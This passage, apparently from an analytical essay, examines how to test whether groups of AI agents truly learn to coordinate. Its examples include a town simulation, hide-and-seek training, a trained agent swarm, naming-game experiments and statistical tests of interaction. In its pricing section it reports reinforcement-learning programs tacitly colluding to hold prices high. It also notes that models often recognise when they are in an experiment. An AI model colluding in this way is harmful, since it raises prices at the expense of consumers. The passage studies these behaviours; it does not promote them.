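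The last intervention is to force one agent to deviate and watch the others. When the first agent starts taking the second agent's quarter, they collide for a few days until the second agent moves to the quarter that the first one left. If the company repeats this with the notes frozen, the collisions continue, so the second agent's response depends on what it learns from the collisions. The other agents might react the same way to any disturbance, so a tester should also force a harmless change, such as having the first agent repair its usual bugs in a different order. If the second agent also leaves its quarter after that change, it isn't responding to collisions.

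### The party in Generative Agents

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to generate the behaviour of 25 agents in a simulated town. In the best-known episode, the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. The researchers had given one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold it at a café from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. They had also given another agent, Maria, a crush on a third, Klaus, and written a paragraph describing each agent's job and relationships.

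Over two simulated days, the number of agents who knew about the party rose from one to 13. The researchers asked each agent whether it knew, and for each one that said yes, they found the conversation in its memory where it had heard the news. Maria helped to decorate the café and invited Klaus. Five of the 12 invited agents came. Of the other seven, three said they had conflicting plans, and four expressed interest but had not planned to come that day.

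Real information spread among the agents and changed what some of them did. In that sense their behaviour changed with experience, and they stored the change in memory. But the hardest part of organising a meeting is agreeing on a time and place, and Isabella had both from the start. The agents learned a fact about one event, and the study doesn't show that they got better at organising events.

Training probably helped the agents coordinate too. Park and colleagues observed that the agents were overly polite and cooperative, and suspected that the cause was the tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. Agents this cooperative may accept an invitation from anyone.

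The study did include memory ablations, but it used them to test how believable the agents' interview answers were. After the run, 100 people ranked the answers, and those from agents with their full memory did best. The researchers did not rerun the town with the ablated agents, so the rankings don't show how many of them would have come to the party.

Two further runs would help. In the first, the researchers would leave out Isabella's plan and count how many agents were in the café at 5 p.m. anyway, since at least Maria was a regular customer. In the second, Isabella would have the plan but her invitations would never arrive. If five agents still came, the invitations had no effect on attendance.

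### Strategies that changed in hide-and-seek

Those agents could learn little about coordination from conversation, but agents that learn by trial and error can change much more. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable objects. Six phases of strategy appeared during training. For example, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers then learned to use ramps to get over obstacles.

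This is much stronger evidence of learning than the party. The agents had no written instructions, their behaviour changed in stages, and training stored each change in their weights. People gave the training a direction by choosing the game, the objects and the reward, but they did not tell the agents to build a shelter.

The order of the phases suggests that each team was responding to the other. To test this, researchers could freeze the seekers' learning just before they start using ramps and keep training the hiders. If the hiders build shelters and then develop no new strategies, the later strategies depended on an opponent that was also learning. If the hiders still go through all of their later phases, longer training was enough.

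Responding to opponents also differs from working with teammates. Two hiders might build a shelter together because each has learned to adapt to the other, or because each has learned to push the nearest box into a gap. A tester could check which by pairing hiders from separate training runs. The tester could also force one hider to leave its usual box behind, in which case a teammate that has learned to cooperate should fetch it.

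### Pricing programs that seem to punish

Economists have used forced deviations to study whether pricing programs learn to collude. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from every price in every situation, and updated it after each round. A situation was the pair of prices the two firms had charged in the previous round, so with 15 possible prices there were 225 situations. The programs often chose prices at random at first, and did so less over time.

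The programs learned to charge high prices without communicating. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round, the rival cut its own price, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness, a strategy that would make undercutting unprofitable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and then ran several of the missing controls. They measured prices with an index:

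collusion index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The trained pairs averaged an index of 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78. After a forced undercut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and 98% of the pairs went back to their old pattern. The original result is therefore reliable, but several other explanations could account for it.

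First, they forced one program to raise its price instead. A firm has no reason to punish a competitor for charging more, but the rival cut its price in 960 pairs. They credit Epivent and Lambin with finding this earlier. A rule that punishes any departure from the agreed price could also cause this drop, so this result alone doesn't rule out punishment.

Next, with learning switched off, they started each pair from all 225 situations. In 914 pairs, every situation led to the same repeating pattern of prices, so such a pair will return to its old prices after any disturbance. As a null control, they also tested pairs of tables filled with random numbers. The random pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for the trained pairs. The trained pairs also returned faster, in about 5 rounds rather than 14. Training clearly had an effect, but a return to high prices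 is weak evidence of a strategy when random tables usually return too.

They then calculated whether cheating was profitable. The one-round undercut in the original test lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the most profitable plan of deviations against the same partner earned an average of 17.5% more than cooperating. The rival's response therefore deterred one simple way of cheating but not the most profitable one. In five pairs trained under the original study's stopping rule, the most profitable plan still gained 10.4%.

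Finally, they paired programs from separate training runs, and the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, close to competitive pricing. Calvano and colleagues had already done a similar test in which the programs kept learning. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the profit gain from collusion in that test fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. Both teams therefore found that the coordination depends mostly on the two programs having trained together.

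Researchers disagree about what the pair of pricing programs has learned. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that collusion is usually called "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and "spurious" if the programs merely fail to discover that undercutting would pay. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) points out that programs with no memory of past prices can also end up with high prices, although they can't punish anyone.

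Incomplete learning fits the new results well. As the programs stop experimenting, they rarely visit situations away from their usual prices, so their estimates for those situations stay poor. Giving them more possible prices makes the estimates worse, since the same amount of experimenting has to cover more situations. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised the number of prices from 15 to 200, the index fell from 0.64 to 0.23.

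Their conclusion may not apply to every pricing program. They built a punishing strategy by hand in the same kind of table, so programs of this type could hold one. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a Q-learning program that learned to punish a deviation for one round and then cooperate again, which made collusion worthwhile for both sides. Researchers also dispute whether the process matters in practice. According to *Artificial Collusion*, Q-learning reaches collusive strategies too slowly to be useful to a firm.

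The high prices in the main experiment still look like learned coordination. The programs arrived at them through experience and stored them in their tables, the prices depend heavily on the partner, and nobody told the programs to keep prices high. The evidence that the programs learned a punishment strategy is much weaker.

### Kimi K2.5's trained swarm

Most language-model agents don't update their weights while they work together, so a trained group such as the swarm in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model is an interesting case. Moonshot AI describes the swarm as up to 100 subagents working "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows". The swarm is a hierarchy, although the word suggests a group with no leader. One orchestrator plans the task, creates the subagents and coordinates them, and *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm in the same way.

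*Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were fixed copies of earlier models, which makes it easier to tell whether the orchestrator's choices caused a success. The orchestrator learned how to use the subagents, but they didn't learn to work with it or with each other, so any learned coordination is in the orchestrator's weights.

Moonshot also rewarded the orchestrator for working in parallel:

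reward = λ₁ × creating subagents + λ₂ × subagents finishing their tasks + quality of the result

Moonshot included the first term because an orchestrator often does everything itself, and the second because it could otherwise collect the first reward by creating subagents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the result.

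The limit on running time also favoured parallel work. For each stage, it counted only the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps instead of 53. The training tasks were also too long to finish easily one step at a time, although their prompts did not include an instruction to work in parallel.

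Parallel work and accuracy both rose during training. This is good evidence that the orchestrator's behaviour changed with experience, but the developers pushed it firmly towards parallel work. A training run without the bonus for creating subagents would show how much the bonus mattered.

Some scripting remained after training. In the evaluations, the description of the tool for assigning tasks included an instruction to launch several agents at once whenever possible. In a demonstration with 32 gameplay videos, the model created one subagent per video. In its written reasoning, the model cited a file of instructions to use parallel subagents for large videos, so this division of the work may not have been entirely its own decision.

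| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 alone | Kimi K2.5 with the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, hard web research | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, broad information gathering | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

These gains show that the whole system is useful, but they don't separate the effect of learned coordination from that of extra computing. On BrowseComp, each subagent could take up to 100 steps. Moonshot reports that the swarm did better than a single agent that clears its history when it gets too long, and used fewer critical steps. However, critical steps measure time and leave out most of the work done in parallel. A fairer test of what training added would compare the orchestrator before and after this training, with the same tools, subagents and total budget.

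Outsiders can't easily run that comparison. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no other public industrial system in its collection whose developers explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator this way, but notes that the data and ablations aren't described fully enough to reproduce. Kimi K2.6 reportedly runs up to 300 subagents, which the survey reasonably treats as information about the product's scale, not as evidence about training.

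### Self-organised against assigned roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* compares ways of organising agents that have not been trained together. The four main arrangements differ in what each agent knows when it starts work. In a pilot with eight agents, another language model graded the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

| Arrangement | What an agent knows about the others | Quality |
|---|---|---|
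| Coordinator | The role that one agent has assigned to it | 0.640 |
| Fixed order of turns, free roles | The finished work of everyone before it | 0.724 |
| Announced intentions | What everyone says they plan to do | 0.510 |
| Full autonomy | Who took which role on earlier tasks | 0.503 |

With 16 agents and a stronger model, the fixed order again scored higher than the coordinator, 0.875 to 0.767, and it did so with two other models too. This is good evidence that having a central agent assign roles isn't always best.

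The study describes its agents as organising themselves without training, and their behaviour isn't evidence of learned coordination. The agents respond to what others have just done, but they would do so on the first task as well as the hundredth. They also invented new roles for almost every task, including 115 different roles in one set of ten tasks. A group that had learned a division of labour would probably keep some of it from task to task.

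Of the four arrangements, the only one that relied on memory of earlier tasks ranked last. The study attributes this to duplicated roles, since agents working at the same time could not see what the others were doing. The comparison therefore changed both the agents' memory and their view of current work. Running the fixed-order group with and without a history of earlier tasks would show whether that history improves results.

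The fixed order might also help because later agents can improve on earlier drafts, regardless of roles. Scrambling the work so that each agent sees output from a different task would test this. Each agent would still know which kinds of role others tend to take but would have no draft to improve.

The study's direct comparison of free and assigned roles gave a smaller and less consistent result. With eight agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, free roles scored 0.594 and assigned roles 0.574. With GLM-5, free roles scored 0.519 and assigned roles again scored 0.574. The study concludes that only strong models benefit from choosing their own roles. That may be right, but two models are weak evidence for a capability threshold, and the tasks were synthetic.

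### Measuring the share of each

Developers can fairly reply that few useful systems are purely scripted or purely learned. Kimi's orchestrator had both training and a tool description that encouraged parallel work, and there is nothing wrong with using both. In such cases a tester can measure how much each one contributes, by removing them separately and together. In the example with four agents:

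| Duplicated work on day 20 | Notes wiped | Notes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction removed | 32% | 8% |
| Instruction kept | 26% | 5% |

With neither the notes nor the instruction, the agents do no better than random choice. Together, the two reduce duplicates by 27 points. The instruction is worth 6 points without the notes but only 3 with them, because the notes already prevent most of the collisions it would prevent. The notes are worth 24 points without the instruction and 21 with it. One reasonable way to divide the credit is to average the two values for each:

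share due to learning = ((24 + 21) / 2) / 27 = 22.5 / 27 ≈ 83%

The instruction accounts for the other 17%. This split shows what keeps the group coordinated on day 20, but not how much the agents would have learned without the instruction. The group that never had it still had 20% duplicates after 20 days, which is only 12 points better than random choice and less than half of the 27 points. A company that wants to shorten a working group's prompt needs the day-20 split, while one about to start a new group needs the result from the group that never had the instruction.

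The same design would work for Kimi. Testers would run the orchestrator before and after its training, each time with and without the sentence about launching agents at once. The shares would apply only to the tasks and stage of training tested. In the example with four agents, learning's share is zero on the first morning because the notes are still empty.

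## Conventions the agents may already know from training

Suppose the four bug-fixing agents are numbered 1 to 4, and on the first morning each takes the quarter of the list that matches its number. They have no notes and have exchanged no messages, and nobody told them to divide the list this way. They all run on the same language model, and any copy of that model named Agent 3 would take the third quarter.

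The tests that remove roles, instructions and memory can't rule out this explanation, because the convention is in the model's weights, which every agent shares. Even after the company had deleted every script, the agents would still divide the list neatly and look self-organised, although no agent had ever influenced another.

### Agents that never meet

A tester can check for conventions the agents already share by running copies of the agent alone, with the same prompts as the group, and counting how often their answers agree. Suppose 20 agents have to agree on one of ten names for a shared folder, and after a day of messages 17 of them (85%) use "fixes". If 80% of isolated copies also choose "fixes", about 16 of the 20 would have used it without any contact, and 17 or more would do so 41% of the time. The 85% agreement is then weak evidence that the messages affected the choice.

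If only 10% of isolated copies choose "fixes", you would expect two out of 20 to choose it, and the chance of 17 or more doing so is far below one in a trillion. Either the agents influenced one another or something else, such as a person or a shared file, influenced them all.

An 80% baseline leaves little room for the messages' effect to appear, so it doesn't show that they had none. A better test would use names on which isolated copies disagree.

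The two figures also have to measure the same thing. Some studies report how often two agents match, not how many use the most common name. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, use this index:

chance that two agents match = sum over all names of m × (m − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

where n is the number of agents and m is the number who chose a given name. If 16 of 20 isolated agents choose "fixes" and the other four each choose something different, the index is 63%. Anyone who compared that with the 85% would find a rise of 22 points, when the share using "fixes" had risen by only 5.

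Real models agree quite often without communicating. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, including a version that asked them to pick the same answer as an unseen partner. The models often did as well as people or better, although people were clearly ahead on the Nottingham questions. Models from the same family agreed more than a mixed set did. One large model often reasoned at length and then picked the first option on the list, so agents that see the same list may agree just because of its order.

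*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests independent copies of one model in games that they play once, without communicating. In one example, both copies chose action A and earned 3 and 2 points. Players who randomised as standard theory prescribes would have averaged 1.2 points each.

This kind of agreement can disappear when the partner runs on a different model. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game in which a light can signal whether an animal is a cat or a dog. Gemini 3 Pro consistently uses "light on" to mean "cat", so two copies of it coordinate at their first meeting. Other models don't share this arbitrary rule, and mixed pairs scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by removing a wall instead.

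### The naming game

The best-known dispute about prior knowledge concerns the naming game, in which players try to agree on a name with nobody in charge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of language-model agents play it in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in Science Advances in 2025).

A group usually had 24 agents, all running the same model, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. At each step, a program picked two agents at random and showed each ten letters in a random order. Both then chose a letter. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points, and if not, each lost 50. The prompt listed the agent's last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points. It described a game between two players without mentioning a group, and nothing rewarded agreement across the whole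 group.

With all four models, the groups came to use a single letter. This happened within 15 rounds of the whole group for three of the models and took longer for Llama 2. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of 200 agents also converged, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

Some letters won much more often than others. With the whole alphabet available, the groups settled on A, which agents with empty memories already preferred. When the only options were Q and M, first choices were close to even, but M won all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, meaning a preference that appears in the group but not in its members at the start. With Claude, M won 26 of 40 runs, which is weak evidence of bias because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

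In the last experiment, the groups began in full agreement on one letter, and a few planted agents always played the other. The table shows how many planted agents it took to make the rest switch.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |

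### The data-leakage objection and the reply

Language models learn from text that includes research on games like this one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may therefore be reproducing a result from that text, and that their behaviour would look the same whether or not they were.

To test whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg described it to 14 models, ten times each. They asked what theory it resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. They were worse at predicting that everyone would converge on one choice, though many did predict it.

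Barrie and Törnberg also complain that the experiment's code narrows an agent's options to the matching name after a success, which makes later agreement trivial. They doubt that disguising the labels would solve the leakage problem, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable. They suggest inventing a completely new game.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends the narrowing rule as a standard part of the naming game. The researchers also gave several models the same description and asked whether the opponent was a single player or a whole population. The models always answered that it was a single player. The researchers argue that an agent with that belief should keep using the first letter that works. Different pairs would then settle on different letters, and the group would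 never agree.

They also argue that recognising the game doesn't tell an agent which letter to choose, and that agents with a memorised strategy would not have given in to a minority. They point out that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without planted agents, although a settled convention is supposed to be stable.

### What prior knowledge can explain

Both sides are partly right about convergence. In the game with two letters, Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a success in its first interaction, and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure. Narrowing its options after a success would therefore have changed little. A model could easily have learned in training to repeat a choice that succeeds and switch after one that fails, and an agent can follow this rule without knowing that it is in a group. The reply's argument about locking on is weaker than it seems, because an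 agent that switches after each failure isn't locked on to anything.

But the rule doesn't specify a letter. Claude's first choices were spread about evenly over the ten letters, so 24 Claude agents that never interacted would have kept choosing different ones. The agents settled on the same letter by interacting, and each kept the result in its memory. They therefore learned to coordinate on that letter, although the skill of settling on one probably came from training.

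Other habits from training are a better explanation than memories of published experiments for why agents settled on M rather than Q, because the literature gives no reason to prefer either letter. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q in only 45%. These differences add up as agents interact.

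*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows how much a group's choice depends on the model. The researchers recorded how likely a single agent was to choose each of two words, for every possible memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate whole groups without running the model again. Groups sometimes reversed the preference of their members. Single Llama agents, for example, preferred "straight" to "gay", while groups of six or more favoured "gay".

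In nearly every case, the winning word became certain once the group was large enough. The group size needed was two agents for one pair of words and about 10,000 for another. When the same word wins every time, the model has largely determined the outcome, even though the agents need to interact to reach it. A tester can check for this by starting many new groups and comparing the winners. An isolated agent's first choice isn't enough to predict the winner, so the tester should also give isolated copies prompts that contain invented histories.

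The minority effect is the hardest result to explain as recall of earlier research. Agents that stuck to a successful choice would have kept the old letter. If they had been imitating the human experiments, they would have switched when the minority reached about 25% of the group, but the actual thresholds ranged from 2% to 67%. The agents were clearly responding to their partners. However, a habit of switching after a failure could produce much the same effect, so the result shows that the agents influenced each other but not that they invented a strategy. The Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned Q unprompted seem to have done so more because of a bias towards M than because of social pressure.

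### Shuffled lists and fixed neighbours

Several studies from 2026 include the controls this dispute calls for. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) first sent Gemini 2.0 Flash 2,000 separate prompts with no history, and it chose among ten letters almost evenly. In the game, 16 agents each had three fixed neighbours and saw the letters in a new order at every decision. A simple rule, choosing the letter that partners had played most often in recent interactions, predicted the agents' choices well.

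Their strongest evidence of influence comes from changing who could meet whom. Groups with tight local clusters kept more competing letters than groups that mixed better. All the groups used the same model and the same kind of prompt, so shared training can't explain the difference.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the order of the options isn't shuffled. Groups of 24 agents chose among ten names, which every agent saw in the same order. With six of the 12 models, the groups converged after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect convergence. Detailed records survived for five of those six, and they show the agents matching on the first name in the list in every one of the first 20 interactions. Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the agents were recalling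 a convention rather than negotiating one.

When each agent got the names in its own random order, these five models no longer agreed at once and needed 75 to 129 interactions. They still settled on the same name, so they probably shared a preference for it. A sixth model, Qwen2.5-7B, took at least 14 times as long as before and converged in only two runs out of three. The new version also replaced unreadable answers with a random name, where the old one had used the first name in the list. That change could explain some of the slowdown, and testing the two changes separately would show how much.

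### Disguised games and changed payoffs

An experiment is hard to disguise from models that are good at working out its purpose. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, found that six frontier models identified a study's aim from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. Older models did so in 50.8% of cases in a pilot review of 39 papers, though some of the rise may be due to the different selection of studies. The paper also reports reruns of five experiments with stricter designs, in which the original group effects often vanished or reversed. The stricter designs changed other things besides the agents' awareness of the experiment, so the reruns don't show how much of the original effects came from that awareness.

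A model can recognise an experiment without acting on that knowledge. Bin Tareaf asked the 12 models to name the experiments they were in, and their ability to do so predicted none of their behaviour. Barrie and Törnberg's questions therefore show that leakage is possible, but not that it produced the conventions.

Changing the payoffs is a better test than asking the models. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so accepting anything less was a mistake. Only one of the 12 models set its threshold correctly. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but lost points by accepting 33 and 37, which looks very much like a memory of the human result.

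A tester could do the same with the naming game by rewarding agents for choosing different letters. Agents that understood the new rule but kept matching each other's letters would be following a habit from training. Barrie and Törnberg suggest using a completely new game, which the agents could not remember from training, but they would still bring general habits such as repeating what worked.

### Groups that start out disagreeing

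If agents start with different preferences, a shared preference can't explain why they come to agree. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed eight agents from each of three models in the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. They filled each agent's memory with 20 copies of its model's meaningless label, for example "fmhja". At each step, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory. The prompt offered no reward, didn't tell the agents to agree, and listed the labels in a new order each time.

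In all seven model families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. The largest Gemma 4 model's label won 78% of its trials, compared with the third expected by chance. Among three models of similar size from different families, none clearly dominated, with shares of 39%, 36% and 25%.

This is strong evidence of influence, since agents had to give up the labels they started with, but it doesn't show that they learned how to coordinate. Minegishi and colleagues explain the result by saying that larger models more strongly favour whatever label is most common in their memory, and that tendency would itself come from training. In groups made up only of Haiku 4.5 agents with empty memories, the model's habits led the agents to agree, but the winning label varied by chance from run to run, unlike the 40 straight wins for M.

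Comparing agents' first choices with their final ones is usually the easiest control, but the agents have to make their first choices before any contact. In *KoAGE* (2026), groups of agents coined new Korean words. For several frontier models, the final word had already appeared in the first episode in 67% to 84% of the sessions that produced a shared word. One agent may have proposed it and the others adopted it, or several may have been about to suggest the same word. If each agent wrote down a word before reading any messages, a tester could tell which had happened. In the study's mixed groups, two of the four models proposed 25 of the 31 shared words, so the other models' agents probably adopted words they would not have chosen themselves.

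## Measuring coordination against chance

A tester can't always rerun a group of agents with its messages blocked or its notes wiped. Sometimes the tester has only a log of what each agent did and when, and has to work out from that whether the agents influenced one another.

The obvious first step is to measure correlation. Suppose two bug-fixing agents each work or pause in a given hour, and each pauses half the time. In the log, both are in the same state in 82% of hours, whereas independent agents would match in 50%.

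Two agents can act alike without coordinating if both depend on the same build server. Suppose the server is down half the time. When it is down, each agent independently pauses in 90% of hours, and when it is up, each pauses in 10%. The agents then both pause or both work in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of hours, although neither has any information about the other.

Agents that react to the same input look coordinated, and this is the main source of error in interpreting recorded behaviour. The tester can avoid it here by comparing only hours in which the server was in the same state. When the server is down, the second agent pauses in 90% of hours whatever the first one does, so its pauses in those hours are no evidence of coordination. This method works only for shared inputs that the tester knows about and has recorded.

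### Mutual information

Correlation can also miss relationships that don't follow a straight line. Mutual information is a more general measure of how much you learn about one agent's behaviour by observing another's. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

I(X; Y) = sum over all combinations of p(x, y) × log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) )

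Here p(x, y) is how often a combination occurs, and p(x) × p(y) is how often it would occur if the agents were independent. If the two are equal for every combination, the mutual information is zero.

Both agents work in 41% of hours, both pause in 41%, and each works alone in 9%. If they were independent, each of these four combinations would occur in 25% of hours. The formula gives 0.32 bits, out of a possible 1. If the tester does the calculation separately for hours with the server up and hours with it down, the result is zero both times. This second calculation is called conditional mutual information.

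### Synergy

Measuring one agent at a time can miss an effect that depends on two. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin to decide whether to flip a switch. The switch ends up in a new position only if exactly one of them flips it, a rule known as exclusive-or. If you know what only one agent did, the chance that the switch ended up in a new position is still 50%, so you need to know what both did to tell whether it changed.

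I(first agent; switch) = 0

I(second agent; switch) = 0

I(both agents; switch) = 1 bit

That bit is synergy, meaning information about an outcome that the agents' actions provide only in combination. A method called partial information decomposition divides the total into four parts:

information from both agents = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundant + synergy

The redundant part is the information you could get from either agent's actions alone. With three agents and the same kind of rule, you learn nothing even from two agents' actions together, so a test of pairs alone can miss synergy in larger groups.

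Synergy doesn't prove that agents interact. The two agents tossed their coins independently, so the mutual information between the tosses is zero, and all the synergy comes from how the switch works. A tester who finds synergy therefore has to work out how much of it the same task would produce with agents that ignore each other.

### The shuffle test

Mutual information estimated from a short log is usually above zero even for unrelated agents, because chance patterns count as information. The average excess is roughly

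(states of X − 1) × (states of Y − 1) / (2 × N × ln 2) bits

for N observations. With 200 hours of data, that is 0.004 bits for agents with two possible states and 0.29 bits for agents with ten.

A shuffle test measures what chance produces in a particular log. It breaks the link between the agents while keeping each agent's own pattern:

1. Calculate the mutual information in the real log.
2. Shift the second agent's record by some number of hours, moving the end round to the beginning, and calculate it again.
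3. Repeat this for every possible shift. A log of 200 hours allows 199.
4. Count how many shifted logs score at least as high as the real one.

If three of the 199 shifted versions overlap at least as much as the real record, the p-value is (3 + 1) / 200, or 2%. Shifting the hours is better than shuffling them because it preserves habits such as working in long stretches. Two agents with that habit can overlap a lot by chance, and shuffling would make that overlap look significant.

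A shift doesn't solve the problem of the shared server, though, because it breaks the agents' common link to the server as well as any link between them. The real log would therefore score higher than nearly every shifted one even though the agents never interact. The tester should instead swap the second agent's hours only with other hours in which the server was in the same state.

### A guessing game with group feedback

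*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these tools to a game in which ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50. The guesses have to add up to a hidden number. After each round, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know the others' guesses or how many others there are.

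Identical agents usually get stuck. If the hidden number is 157 and all ten agents keep halving the range, they each guess 25, 12, 18, 15 and then 16, for totals of 250, 120, 180, 150 and 160. After that they can only alternate between 15 and 16. To reach 157, seven agents have to guess 16 while three guess 15, and nothing in the game specifies which.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave the rules and advised agents to halve the range. The persona prompt added a description of a character for each agent to play. The theory-of-mind prompt, named after the ability to reason about what others think, also told agents to consider what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to complement them.

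The analysis used each guess's distance from an equal share of the hidden number, sorted into high and low. One measure was the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting both of their next ones. Another looked at the whole group's error, meaning the distance of its total from the hidden number:

score = I(error now; error next round) − sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; error next round)

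A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its future error better than the agents' separate guesses do. A third measure was how much information three agents' guesses together give about the next error.

Riedl compared these measures with two kinds of shuffle. The first exchanged guesses among the agents within a round, which keeps the total but erases any lasting roles. The second rearranged rounds in time. According to the paper's appendix, it moves all the agents' rounds together, so it also disrupts each agent's own pattern over time. An agent that merely follows the feedback has such a pattern, so scoring higher than the shuffled data is weak evidence of interaction. For a stricter comparison, Riedl simulated agents that mechanically halve the range and measured only how the real agents departed from them.

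The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts, but the measures of coordination did. Pair synergy was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Only the theory-of-mind groups scored above chance on the third measure. Lasting differences between agents, such as one agent regularly guessing higher than the rest, were also most common in these groups.

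The score based on the group's error is harder to interpret because only 3.5% of groups had significant results on their own, fewer than chance alone should produce, yet a test that combined all the groups was highly significant.

Under the stricter comparison, with guesses sorted into three levels instead of two, only the theory-of-mind groups showed pair synergy (p = 0.025). This is the best evidence in the study that agents did more than follow the feedback. But when Riedl kept the three levels and corrected only for steady trends over time, the groups given the other two prompts showed synergy and the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.991). Riedl attributes this to sparse data, which is plausible, but a finding that depends so much on the choice of correction needs repeating with the analysis fixed in advance.

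A replay would be a more direct control. Each agent would get feedback recorded from another group, so the agents would still share an input but their guesses could not influence one another. Any synergy that remained would not be due to interaction.

### When a prompt produces the coordination

Riedl changed the prompts but kept the game the same, so the prompts very likely caused the differences in coordination. The coordination was only partly "emergent", because the theory-of-mind prompt told agents to think about roles and complement the group. The idea of dividing up the work therefore came from a person, but the agents had to use the feedback to settle who should guess high and who should guess low.

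The agents' characters may also explain some of the division of roles. A cautious character, for example, might guess low in every group. Riedl found that no particular character affected a group's success or synergy, but each character could still keep taking the same role. A tester could check this by placing the same character in many groups.

The extra coordination also had no clear benefit. Of the four other models Riedl tested, only Llama 3.1 70B did best with the theory-of-mind prompt, succeeding 61% of the time, compared with 59% with personas and 53% with the plain prompt. Qwen3 succeeded 71% of the time with personas and 58% with theory of mind. Luck may account for some of the successes under any prompt. In preliminary runs, increasing the randomness of the model's output from its lowest setting to 1 raised the odds of success by about 50%, probably because random differences can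 also break a tie between identical agents.

### Messages that change nothing

The agents in that game couldn't talk. When agents can, a tester might measure whether their messages carry information, but an informative message may have no effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which a message depends on what its sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which a message changes what its receiver does.

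In one study, pairs of agents learned to play simple games by trial and error. Each round used a new random payoff table that both agents could see. The agents exchanged symbols and then acted at the same time. In the smallest games, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202, well above the level for random messages. The agents appeared to have learned to announce their moves.

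Lowe and colleagues then trained agents with every message replaced by a random symbol before the receiver saw it. The mutual information between the original message and the sender's action was practically the same, at 0.198, although no message could have influenced the receiver. The signalling was a by-product of using one neural network to produce both the message and the action, which tended to make the two vary together. With separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

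The agents also had little to gain from using the messages. A program trained to predict an agent's move did about as well with the payoff table alone as with both the table and the message.

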